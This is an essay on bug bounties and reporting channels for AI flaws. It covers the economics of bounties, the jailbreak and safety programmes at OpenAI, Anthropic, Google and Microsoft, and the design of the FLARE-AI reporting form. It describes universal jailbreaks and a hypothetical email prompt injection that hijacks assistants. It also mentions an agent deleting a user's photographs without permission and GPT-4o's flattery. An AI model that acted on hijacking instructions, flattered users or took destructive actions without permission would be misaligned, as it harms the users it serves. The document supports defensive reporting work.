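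Rewards also have to offset the falling supply of easy bugs. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that most discoveries came soon after launch. After that, the rate of discovery was proportional to the programme's age raised to the power of −0.4, so it fell by about a quarter each time the age doubled. Later bugs earned more on average, but not enough to make up for being harder to find. A hunter could usually earn more by finding a few bugs in one programme and then moving to another.

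A programme could counter this decline by recruiting more people. The number of bugs rose slightly faster than the number of hunters, so a programme with twice as many hunters would receive about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues suggest that people with different skills and habits notice different flaws, and that each person soon runs out of things to find in the same software. They advise companies to keep recruiting new people instead of focusing on those who have already done well.

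Maillart and colleagues also found that existing programmes received fewer reports in months when more new ones opened. Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of this kind in their larger dataset, which included private, invitation-only programmes. They point out that companies may open bounties because they see others doing well. But that would tend to make new programmes appear alongside more reports, so it can't easily explain the fall in Maillart and colleagues' data. It is still unclear how far bounties take reports from one another.

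### What bug hunters want

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their work, then asked another 159 to rate the importance of each item. They also interviewed 24 people in depth.

They used the ratings to calculate a score for each benefit of bug hunting. The chance that a hunter values one benefit above another is the first benefit's score divided by the sum of the two scores. For example, money scored 0.191 and learning scored 0.170, so the chance that a hunter values money above learning is 0.191 ÷ 0.361, or 53%.

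| Benefit | Score | Chance that a hunter values money more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | 0.191 | – |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment or challenge | 0.140 | 58% |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | 62% |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% |
| Career prospects | 0.091 | 68% |
| Community | 0.071 | 73% |
| Helping others | 0.062 | 75% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 | 94% |

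Money ranked first among hunters' motives, just ahead of learning. The low score for reputation is more surprising, since researchers had often assumed that hunters who cared little about the size of the bounty were working for fame. Hunters may instead keep working for modest rewards because they learn from the work and enjoy it. A company can offer more learning and enjoyment without raising its bounties, for instance by publishing reports once it has fixed the bugs. Of the 24 people interviewed, 18 said they learned from such reports.

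Eight of the 24 described motives that mattered more to them than money. One reported bugs whether or not anyone paid, explaining, "I just want to make companies secure". Another sometimes chose programmes that paid nothing because bugs were easy to find there. Hunters' biggest complaint was slow or missing replies, followed by responses they considered unfair, such as a lower reward than expected. Two said they sometimes did not report a possible bug, to avoid an argument over whether it fell within the rules.

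The survey covered people who were already hunting bugs, and most of those who rated the benefits had probably published at least one report. It leaves out anyone who gave up early or never started. Someone who reports one alarming chatbot answer is unlikely to do it for the learning or the challenge, so their motives may be quite different from those in the table.

### Can payment drive out goodwill?

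One objection to bounties is that someone who would have reported a flaw out of concern for others could start to think about the payment and decide it is too low. Legal scholars and psychologists call this motivational crowding-out. In *Money That Costs Too Much*, Underhill describes how financial rewards for good behaviour may undermine motives such as professionalism or civic duty.

The 2006 blog post *crowding out of intrinsic motivations* advised volunteer software projects to do more research before expanding payments to contributors. Its author had read studies suggesting that goodwill doesn't return once payment has destroyed it, but acknowledged that none of the research was conclusive.

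The best experiments on reporting concern whistleblowers, employees who reveal wrongdoing at work, and their results conflict. *Whistleblowing* (Schmolke and Utikal, 2016) found in a laboratory experiment that people were more likely to report misconduct when they were offered rewards, faced fines for staying silent, or were simply told to report. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested whether rewards weaken the effect of social judgement by varying both the money and whether participants could expect other people's approval or disapproval. Rewards again increased reporting, and they did not substantially weaken the effect of social judgement.

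However, *The incentives matrix* (2010) reports that offering money sometimes reduces reporting of illegal conduct. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which, in some contexts, people reported less with an incentive programme than with none. This could happen when a scheme pays only for large frauds, because an employee who discovers a small one may infer that nobody cares about it.

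A whistleblower also accuses somebody, often a colleague, and may feel uneasy about being paid for it. A chatbot user who reports a dangerous answer doesn't get a colleague into trouble, so they should feel less of this unease. The problem of exclusions seems more likely to apply to chatbot users. If an AI company advertised 100,000 dollars for a rare security flaw and nothing for harmful medical advice, users might conclude that the company didn't want to hear about the advice.

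Payment can also discourage people who aren't offered it. *Strategic Interaction Between Crowd and In-house Contributions* treats the introduction of the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid outsiders for finding flaws in widely used software, as a natural experiment. In-house contributors did less of the work that outsiders were now paid to do. They may have resented the payments, or they may have sensibly turned to other tasks, in which case little was lost.

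Google's reward increase can't show whether introducing payment damages goodwill, because Google already paid for bugs and any damage would have happened years earlier. Sridhar and Ng likewise studied only programmes that paid cash. The closest evidence about introducing a payment comes from medicine, where small rewards to doctors and patients did not visibly reduce their willingness to take part. Overall, the evidence suggests that payment usually increases reporting but can backfire when people take the terms as a sign of what the company values.

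### Bounties for ordinary AI users

An AI company that raised its top reward to $100,000 would probably get more work and better reports from professionals. It could also direct their efforts by paying most for the failures it most wanted to find. It probably wouldn't get many more reports from people who use a chatbot for homework or recipes.

These users mainly need the reward to cover the trouble of reporting. In the earlier example of a 10-minute form, a 5% chance of acceptance and time worth 30 dollars an hour, a reward of just over 100 dollars was enough. If the company raised it to 1,000 dollars, the same person would report the same failure. The higher reward would bring in some people who value their time more or think their chances are worse, but most of the extra money would go to people who would have reported anyway.

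A small, dependable payment should suit incidental reporters better than a large prize that few of them will win. If the company paid 6 dollars for every report with the necessary details, and users were confident of meeting that standard, the payment would cover the same 10 minutes. The company would also have to stop people from provoking bad answers to collect the money, and a bad chatbot answer is easier to provoke than a drug reaction.

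A shortage of things to find may be less of a problem for AI bounties than for software bounties, because companies replace their models so often and each new model may fail in ways nobody has reported yet. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing bug hunters' attention to major software updates, possibly with a temporary increase in rewards. A developer could do the same in the first weeks after releasing a model, when a report is most likely to concern something new and engineers can still reproduce the failure.

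Ordinary users are probably also more motivated by goodwill than professionals are. Bug hunters ranked helping others near the bottom of their list of motivations, whereas patients who had suffered drug reactions gave it as their main reason for reporting. A company could reduce the risk of losing this goodwill by accepting unpaid reports through the same form and saying that it also wants reports of failures that don't qualify for a reward.

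No published experiment seems to have tested any of this on AI users, though a developer could run one quite cheaply. When users gave an answer a thumbs-down, the developer could randomly assign them to be offered nothing, 5 dollars or 25 dollars for a report, then compare how many in each group completed a report and how many of the reports were useful. If the users offered 5 dollars sent fewer useful reports than those offered nothing, payment would have displaced goodwill. If 5 dollars worked nearly as well as 25, that would support the idea that incidental reporters need only enough to compensate them for the effort of reporting.

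## Which AI safety problems do companies pay people to report?

AI companies pay mainly for reports of attacks, and seldom for reports of the bad answers and misbehaving agents that ordinary users come across. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviews the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. About 40% of the companies ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports under published rules but didn't pay for them, and 8% offered little more than a contact address. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 36%.

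Only 48 of the companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model without permission) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
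| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Companies agree most about paying for reports of flaws that would count as security problems in any software, such as a chatbot leaking one customer's files to another. It hardly matters whether the attacker used an old technique or a new one to cause the leak. Companies agree much less about paying for reports of problems with what a model tells its user.

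Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database to companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of these incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The mismatch is probably smaller than it looks, because the database relies on news coverage and companies often fix technical flaws quietly. Some companies also accept reports of problems that their policies don't mention. Cursor's developer, for example, had fixed a prompt injection flaw in the coding tool although its policy didn't mention AI flaws.

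### OpenAI's public safety bounty

These policies date from August 2025 or earlier, when OpenAI still refused to pay for most safety problems. In its 2024 bounty rules, OpenAI said such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directed people who got a model "to say bad things" to a separate form, which offered no reward.

OpenAI partly reversed this position on 25 March 2026, when it opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public. The programme covers harmful behaviour by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban. Reports on the last two protect the company more directly than they protect its users.

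If text planted by an attacker hijacks somebody's agent and makes it do harm or leak private information, the attack has to work at least 50% of the time to qualify. For other harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI's announcement sets no percentage but requires "plausible and material harm". General jailbreaks don't qualify, and OpenAI won't pay for results such as rude language or easily searchable information. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

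OpenAI's bounty programme for abuse and safety risks pays up to 7,500 dollars for a report. To earn that much, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommend a remedy, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The programme otherwise follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, which in 2024 required people to keep a flaw confidential until the company authorised publication. OpenAI aimed to authorise it within 90 days.

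OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for good reports and for loyal bug hunters can bring the total to $172,000.

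There is no evidence that the increase applies to safety reports, as Pogorelec describes it as a rise in security bounties and doesn't mention the safety programme. If the safety maximum is still 7,500 dollars, someone who reports an exceptional security flaw can earn about 23 times as much. A safety report could still qualify for the higher rewards if OpenAI's staff decided that it described a security flaw and moved it to the security programme. But Google's experience suggests that professional bug hunters tend to choose work that pays more, so the gap may draw some of them away from safety.

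### Six awards

The safety bounty had made only six awards by the middle of 2026, according to a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The average award over the previous three months was 250 dollars, the lowest amount the programme pays.

The critic also wrote that the programme started in July 2025, which would spread the six awards over about a year. That date conflicts with OpenAI's announcement, though it could refer to an earlier private phase. The post describes terms for a biology bounty that OpenAI replaced on 9 July 2026, so the critic probably wrote it before then. If all the awards followed the public launch, OpenAI made them within about three and a half months, or roughly two a month.

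An earlier count makes the other figures plausible. A few days after the launch, Quinn found two awards averaging 500 dollars, as reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The average in the critic's three-month window equalled the minimum, so every award in that window was for 250 dollars, and at least one of the first two must have fallen outside it. If the four later awards were all for the minimum, OpenAI had paid about 2,000 dollars in total.

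OpenAI's security bounty opened in April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and had made 417 awards by the time of Quinn's article, or about 12 a month. The average payment over the latest three months was $591, although the maximum was already $100,000. Small awards are therefore normal in the security bounty, as they are for safety reports.

The critic thought the most likely reason for so few awards was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the bounty, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. Six awards out of ten reports would suggest that few people were sending reports, while six out of a thousand would suggest that most reports didn't meet the rules. The critic complained that OpenAI doesn't publish what it has accepted and rejected, or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

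This is the critic's most useful complaint, because it would be easy to address. OpenAI could publish the number of reports it received and a few examples of rejected ones, with dangerous details removed. Bug hunters would then waste less time on reports that had no chance of being accepted, and someone deciding whether to spend 40 minutes on a form would have some idea of their chances.

### Jailbreaks by invitation

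OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden questions instead of just one. The rewards are much larger than those offered by OpenAI's public safety bounty. Both companies limit their current programmes to biological dangers, choose participants from applicants and require a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI began with temporary competitions. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered 25,000 dollars to the first person to get answers to ten biological and chemical safety questions with a single prompt, and 10,000 dollars to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI (2026) made a later competition a permanent private programme in July 2026 and doubled the main reward from 25,000 to 50,000 dollars. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience.

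Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to 35,000 dollars for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI filters that screen conversations with its models. Participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model for testing. Anthropic pays more when the jailbreak produces more detailed and accurate answers.

The non-disclosure agreement lets participants reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, while Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. There is good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it can still extract weapons information. There is less reason once it has been fixed, although it may still help somebody devise a new one.

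Earlier rounds indicate how much work this involves. Anthropic offered up to 15,000 dollars per jailbreak in a round it announced in August 2024. It reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task without finding a universal jailbreak. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and the winners received 55,000 dollars in total. That is about 15 dollars per hour across all participants, most of whom received nothing. In May 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum to 25,000 dollars for another invited round, which lasted about a week.

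These programmes are more like hired testing than a channel for user reports. The company chooses the people, the questions and the model, so it can compare attempts and learn whether a particular safeguard works. A user who gets a dangerous answer by accident can't join the programme afterwards to claim a reward.

### Google and Microsoft

Google's bounty for AI flaws is open to the public but focuses on security. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced it in October 2025, about two years after Google began accepting reports of AI flaws in an older bounty. The new programme includes attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak private information or steal a model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports a top reward of $20,000 for finding a way to alter a victim's data through a flagship product such as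 the Gemini app. An outstanding report can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

Google had paid more than 430,000 dollars for reports of AI flaws by the time it opened the new programme. This was a small part of its bounty spending, which was 12 million dollars in 2024 alone.

Google doesn't pay for reports of jailbreaks or of "alignment issues", meaning cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer or user wants. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections as excluded. Eligibility seems to depend more on the result than the method, because a prompt injection can qualify if it makes a Google product take a harmful action against the user.

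Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays between 250 and 30,000 dollars for security flaws in its consumer AI assistant. The flaw must be reproducible on the latest version, and the payment depends on the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. For example, a critical code injection flaw earns 30,000 dollars with a high-quality report but 10,000 with a poor one. Participants have to follow Microsoft's coordinated disclosure policy, under which they give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it.

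Prompt injections that affect only the person who wrote them don't qualify for a bounty, and neither do problems with content. Users can still report content problems through the same portal by choosing "AI derived harm". Microsoft (2025) reported spending 17 million dollars on all its bounties for the year but gave no separate total for AI.

| Programme | What it pays for | Who may enter | Proof required | Top reward | Known payouts |
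| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI safety | Harmful agent actions, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | The public | Success at least half the time for prompt injections; material harm for other agent actions | $7,500 | Six awards by mid-2026, about $2,000 in all |
| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | Chosen applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | Success on a fixed set of questions | $50,000 | None known |
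| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Chosen applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement | Detailed answers to a fixed set of questions | $35,000 | $55,000 in the public challenge of 2025 |
| Google AI | Attacks on users' data and accounts, theft of models | The public | An attack with a clear security or abuse impact | $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports | More than $430,000 by October 2025 |
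| Microsoft Copilot | Security flaws | Security researchers | Reproducible on the latest version | $30,000 | No separate figure |

Even a public programme may be open only briefly or only to a particular group. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Only participants in one of Microsoft's hacking events could earn rewards.

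### Why bad answers rarely earn money

Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight companies said the flaws had no demonstrable impact, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five objected that the flaws couldn't be reproduced reliably, four thought the risk was low, and two thought the flaws couldn't be patched.

OpenAI's old objection, that safety problems aren't discrete bugs, is partly right. An engineer can often fix a security hole in a website with a few lines of code, while a tendency to give bad medical advice may require retraining the model and can return in the next version. But a company pays for reports to learn about problems, and it may want to know about a problem even if fixing it takes months. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 wasn't a discrete bug either, but OpenAI fixed the worst of it by going back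 to an earlier model.

Google has argued that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. This is a good reason not to pay someone for making a chatbot swear at them, but it doesn't justify ignoring a jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon, because the victims would be other people. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks in biology, so they evidently accept this point. They set the questions in advance, which also avoids arguments over whether each answer is harmful enough to reward.

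A stronger objection is that there could be too many reports to pay for. If 100,000 people each reported one bad answer and the company paid the minimum of $250 for each, it would owe $25 million, more than Microsoft paid in a year for flaws of every kind. A company could pay only for new problems, but it would then have to decide whether two differently worded prompts had exposed the same weakness. Software bounty programs have this difficulty too, but engineers can often trace two reports to the same line of code.

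Google also believes that a bounty is not "the right format" for problems with content. It asks people to report them inside the product, with details of the model and the context. That is sensible, but a company could still pay for the most useful reports it receives this way. Piao and colleagues don't go as far as recommending that bounties cover content, but they want companies at least to track these problems through dedicated channels and share data with outside researchers.

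A bounty can work for harms that aren't security flaws if the company defines the task well. In 2021 Twitter released the code of an algorithm that cropped images and offered prizes of up to 3,500 dollars for showing how it could harm people. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. Entrants could run the algorithm as often as they liked, which matters because demonstrating bias takes more than one picture. The travel company Skyscanner currently gives bug hunters example queries for testing its AI for bias.

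### How often must a failure recur?

The critic's main objection to the OpenAI bounty was its requirement that a flaw be reproducible at least half the time, which the critic treats as a rule for every report. According to OpenAI's announcement, the requirement applies only to prompt injection and data theft. The programme's detailed rules, as the critic quotes them, also allow high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can prove that the result wasn't "a one-off fluke". OpenAI may therefore be more flexible than the 50% figure suggests, but the person who reports the flaw still has to prove it.

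Even for prompt injection, 50% is a high threshold. Suppose an attacker emails 1,000 people whose AI assistants read their mail, and instructions hidden in the email hijack one in ten of those assistants. About 100 people become victims. The flaw falls below the threshold, but any company would want to know about it.

Accidents can be much rarer and still do a lot of damage. If an agent wrongly deletes files in one task out of 1,000, a user would have to repeat the task about 690 times to have an even chance of seeing it happen again. If people give the agent a million tasks a day, it wrongly deletes files in about 1,000 of them.

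Engineers have a practical reason to prefer flaws that recur often, because it is easier to tell whether a fix has worked. If an attack succeeded half the time before a fix, and the fix did nothing, there is only a 3% chance that the attack would fail five times in a row. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, engineers would need about 3,500 clean runs to have the same confidence. Each run of an agent may take several minutes and cost money, so checking a rare failure can be expensive.

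If the 50% threshold is meant to exclude flukes, it also has the flaw of ignoring the number of attempts. A researcher who succeeds once in two attempts meets it with very little evidence, while one who succeeds ten times in 100 misses it despite showing convincingly that the attack works. OpenAI could instead ask for the number of attempts and successes, and base the reward on how often the attack works and how much harm it does.

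The critic suggested going further and perhaps paying for a flaw that someone has seen only once, because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time succeeds after about 100 attempts on average, so a low success rate offers little protection against a patient attacker. But someone who has seen a jailbreak work once doesn't know whether its success rate is 1% or one in a million. Paying the full reward for a single success would also encourage people to submit lucky results without testing them. It would be better to pay a small amount for the first report and more if the company confirms the flaw.

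### One folder of photographs

The rules most disadvantage people who come across a failure during ordinary use. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to tidy a folder of photographs, and it deletes 200 of them without permission. The user saves the agent's record of its actions but can't reproduce the failure.

If the agent is OpenAI's, the report fits the safety bounty's scope because it describes a harmful action by an agent, and the loss of 200 photographs is arguably material harm. The 50% rule doesn't apply, because no attacker was involved. But the user still has to show that the deletion wasn't a fluke, and the record proves only that it happened once. OpenAI could choose to pay, but it would probably reject the report or ask for evidence that the user can't provide.

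Anthropic's model safety bounty would not pay, however good the evidence, because it covers only jailbreaks on biological threats. The user could write to the company's safety address without expecting a reward. If a security flaw in the software had caused the deletion, the user could report it to Anthropic's security programme, but an ordinary user would have no easy way of knowing whether a flaw was the cause.

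Google pays for reports of attacks that change a victim's data, but no attacker caused the loss of these 200 photographs. The agent misunderstood the request or ignored its limits, which looks more like the alignment issues that Google excludes. The user could report the problem inside the product, or hope that Google would use its discretion to accept it as another kind of abuse or security problem. Microsoft would probably also reject the report, because its Copilot bounty requires a reproducible security flaw.

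If a web page had contained hidden instructions to delete the photographs, a researcher who could repeat that attack might earn up to 7,500 dollars from OpenAI or 20,000 from Google, although the user would have lost the same files. Companies have some reason to pay more for reports of such attacks, since a criminal could use them against many people. But an accident can also affect many people, and the user's report may be the first sign of it.

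The company could investigate the accident without asking the user to reproduce it. If it has records of other people's tasks and its privacy rules allow, it could search them for deletions that nobody had approved. If it found 40 more, the report would have revealed a real flaw, and the company could pay the user for reporting it.

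## How much work is it to report an AI problem?

The user whose AI agent deleted 200 photographs might want to report the loss even without a reward. The work this takes depends largely on the form. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and counted the fields in each form (the boxes and menus a person can fill in). They examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since. The table gives their counts, with their own system, FLARE-AI, in the last row. A range means that some fields appear only after certain answers.

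| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic's disclosure programme | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9 to 20 | 10 |
| AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13 to 19 | 11 |
| OpenAI's Report Content form | Safety incidents | 6 to 9 | 12 to 15 | 8 |
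| AI Incident Database | All kinds | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| The OECD's proposed framework | All kinds | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| Google's AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8 to 9 | 10 to 12 | 12 |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty for AI flaws | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies | All kinds | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23 to 29 | 13 |
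| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 | 17 |
| FLARE-AI | All kinds | 6 | 17 to 30 | 22 |

OpenAI's form for bug hunters had four required fields, while its Report Content form for the general public had between six and nine. The people with the least practice at reporting therefore had to fill in more required fields, even though their form covered fewer kinds of information.

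Longer forms don't always collect more kinds of information. MITRE's form had 53 fields and covered 19 kinds, while the OECD's had 29 fields and covered 21. A form can even cover more kinds of information than it has fields, because the recipient can infer some of it. For example, OpenAI's bounty form doesn't need a field for the company that made the system.

The number of fields is also only a rough guide to effort. An email address takes a few seconds to type, while clear instructions for reproducing a failure might take an hour to write, yet each may count as one field.

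Longpre and colleagues identified five recurring problems from this comparison and their consultations with experts. Reporting channels are hard to find, their scope is unclear, their forms don't collect some useful details, recipients rarely share reports with each other, and few systems include instructions for handling material that is illegal to possess.

### Finding the right form

Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know what reporting options existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew about coordinating bodies such as CERT and CISA, which are more familiar to people in software security. Developers often add to the confusion by having two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Ordinary chatbot users are unlikely to know more about how to report a problem than these researchers did.

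In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre says that people who find a flaw either email the developer privately and never hear of it again, or post it on social media to shame the company. Longpre thinks neither approach ensures that anyone fixes the problem.

Someone who finds a channel may still not know whether it accepts their kind of report. Three of the four developers' forms in the comparison accepted only reports of vulnerabilities. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its bounty covers only three and directs reports of content violations elsewhere. At OpenAI, more than one channel may cover the same kind of flaw. The user with the deleted photographs would have to read several sets of rules to learn that most of these forms were written with attackers in mind.

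Reporting systems also classify harm differently. AIAAIC and the OECD each developed their own list of harms, and the AI Incident Database has used another, so a report written for one system doesn't easily fit another's categories.

Researchers were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous, whether they could publish their findings, and whether the recipient would tell anyone else. The answers depend on the system. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports (Anthropic's disclosure programme, CERT and the AI Incident Database), while nine allowed public disclosure.

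FLARE-AI has a page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each one. Visitors can sort the list by type of organisation or by type of flaw. The list should be useful to researchers, but chatbot users who don't know about OpenAI's form probably don't know about FLARE-AI either.

### Short forms and useful reports

The security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI wanted a simple form and warned that too many required fields would lead to fewer reports. Developers, who receive the reports, wanted enough detail to investigate, starting with the exact model and product the person had used.

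Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, because that affects how urgently they must act. Of the forms compared, only CERT's and Google's included this question.

But some extra questions are useless because reporters can't answer them. Academics pointed out that FLARE-AI asked whether a flaw came from the training data, the feedback process or the system prompt, which an outsider may be unable to find out. An early version also had no "unknown" option for the model, so people who didn't know which one they had used would have had to guess. A wrong guess could be worse than a blank, because engineers might then test the wrong model.

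Neither a short form nor a long one is always better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people start a report. With a short form, 600 finish, but only 10% of their reports have enough detail for an engineer to act on, which gives 60 usable reports. With a long form, only 200 finish, but 40% of their reports are usable, which gives 80. A company that compared only the number of finished reports would choose the short form and get fewer usable ones.

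The company could get more usable reports by following up on short ones. If its staff wrote to the people behind the 100 most promising reports that lacked important details, and half replied with what was missing, the number of usable reports would rise from 60 to 110. This requires a way to contact the reporter. FLARE-AI originally required contact information but now makes it optional, with an explanation of why it helps.

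FLARE-AI's main answer to the conflict is to ask only the questions that seem relevant. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

Later questions depend on earlier answers. For instance, questions about attackers appear only when malicious use is plausible. Six fields are required, and people who want to give more detail can fill in up to 30.

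The user whose photographs were deleted would say that harm had occurred, that no attacker seemed to be involved and that the report did not involve child abuse. They would then name the agent, choose the kind of harm and describe what happened. They could also upload the agent's record of its actions and explain what the file shows. In the last of the form's eight steps, they would download the finished report and choose who should receive it.

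Several details of the form changed after the consultations. The question about the type of harm now comes before the written description, to guide what people write. The form asks separately how severe a flaw is for an individual and for society, because academics noted that a problem like sycophancy might look minor in one conversation but be serious across millions. The section called "policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because the old label seemed to make reporters admit wrongdoing.

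This design relies on the reporter's first answers, which may be the hardest to get right. The photograph user can't easily tell whether an attacker could trick the same agent into deleting files. If they wrongly answer no, they won't see the security questions, and the report may go to people who handle accidents instead of people who handle attacks.

### One flaw, several companies

Reporting takes more work when a flaw affects more than one company. Suppose a researcher discovers an attack that works on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Anthropic's form has five required fields, Google's has eight or nine and OpenAI's bounty form has four, so reporting the attack to all three companies means filling in 17 or 18 fields, compared with six through FLARE-AI.

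This comparison shows FLARE-AI at its best. If the attack affected only ChatGPT, filling in OpenAI's own four fields would be quicker. The advantage is also smaller for people who write thorough reports. Someone who filled in every field would complete 26 to 39 across the three companies' forms, compared with 17 to 30 on FLARE-AI. The companies also ask for much of the same information, so a researcher could copy the description from one form to the next.

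Still, reporting takes longer when a flaw affects many systems. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more. An eight-hour day would allow 40 minutes for each, the same as the long form in the earlier example. At 30 dollars an hour, the researcher would give up 240 dollars' worth of time, mostly to protect people who use other companies' products.

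Researchers have to report a flaw to each developer themselves because recipients seldom pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. Eight of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's and Google's, had some process for sharing reports or coordinating with others, but that doesn't show how often the process is used. Companies may be reluctant to give a rival useful information.

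FLARE-AI puts each report into a standard, machine-readable format and suggests recipients based on its contents. If the report names a model, the suggestions include the model's developer, along with any relevant security bodies and incident databases. The reporter chooses which of them receive it. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy, which is sensible because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

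But much of this was still only planned when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. After filling in six fields, a researcher might still have had to download the report and send it to any other organisations by hand.

FLARE-AI can already send reports to VINCE, the platform that the CERT Coordination Center uses to handle software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts review each report that VINCE receives from FLARE-AI and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a CVE number, a standard public identifier. Help with disclosure may matter more than having fewer form fields to fill in, because the person who finds a flaw often doesn't know which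 other products have it.

Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report problems, and they leave that question to future research. The security researchers who tested early versions had agreed to take part, so their sessions are weak evidence of whether someone without that commitment would finish the form. No later figures on FLARE-AI's use or its effect on reporting appear to be public.

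### Material that is illegal to possess

Reporting an AI problem can also put the user at risk of prosecution. Image generators sometimes produce child sexual abuse material, and possessing it may be a crime whatever the person's intentions. A user who saves such an image as evidence, or attaches it to a report, could therefore break the law.

Of the 12 systems compared, only the AI Incident Database was credited with guidance on this. Google's bounty at least directs researchers to a separate process for reporting illegal content.

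Child-safety organisations suggested that FLARE-AI use two routes. The reporter would send the evidence to a specialist body, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. FLARE-AI would receive a stripped-down report without the material itself. Some experts also wanted to remove the free-text boxes from these reports, because distributing even a detailed description might be illegal.

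FLARE-AI is stricter. If someone answers yes to its question about child sexual abuse material, the form blocks the report and explains which authorities to contact. This protects the reporter and FLARE-AI's recipients, but the model's developer won't learn of the failure through the form. A report that named only the model and the type of failure could have alerted the developer without passing on any images.

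### What the product could fill in

An ordinary user shouldn't need most of these forms. A ChatGPT user can select the safety option behind the thumbs-down icon in three taps, which is much less work than searching for an external form. But the user has to guess that the icon for bad answers is also for reporting dangerous ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that a product could offer a report option during or after each interaction, or send one in a follow-up.

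The product could also fill in much of the report automatically. A completed FLARE-AI report has six core items: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of harm and the time. A chatbot could supply the identifier, the system and the time, along with the model version and the conversation.

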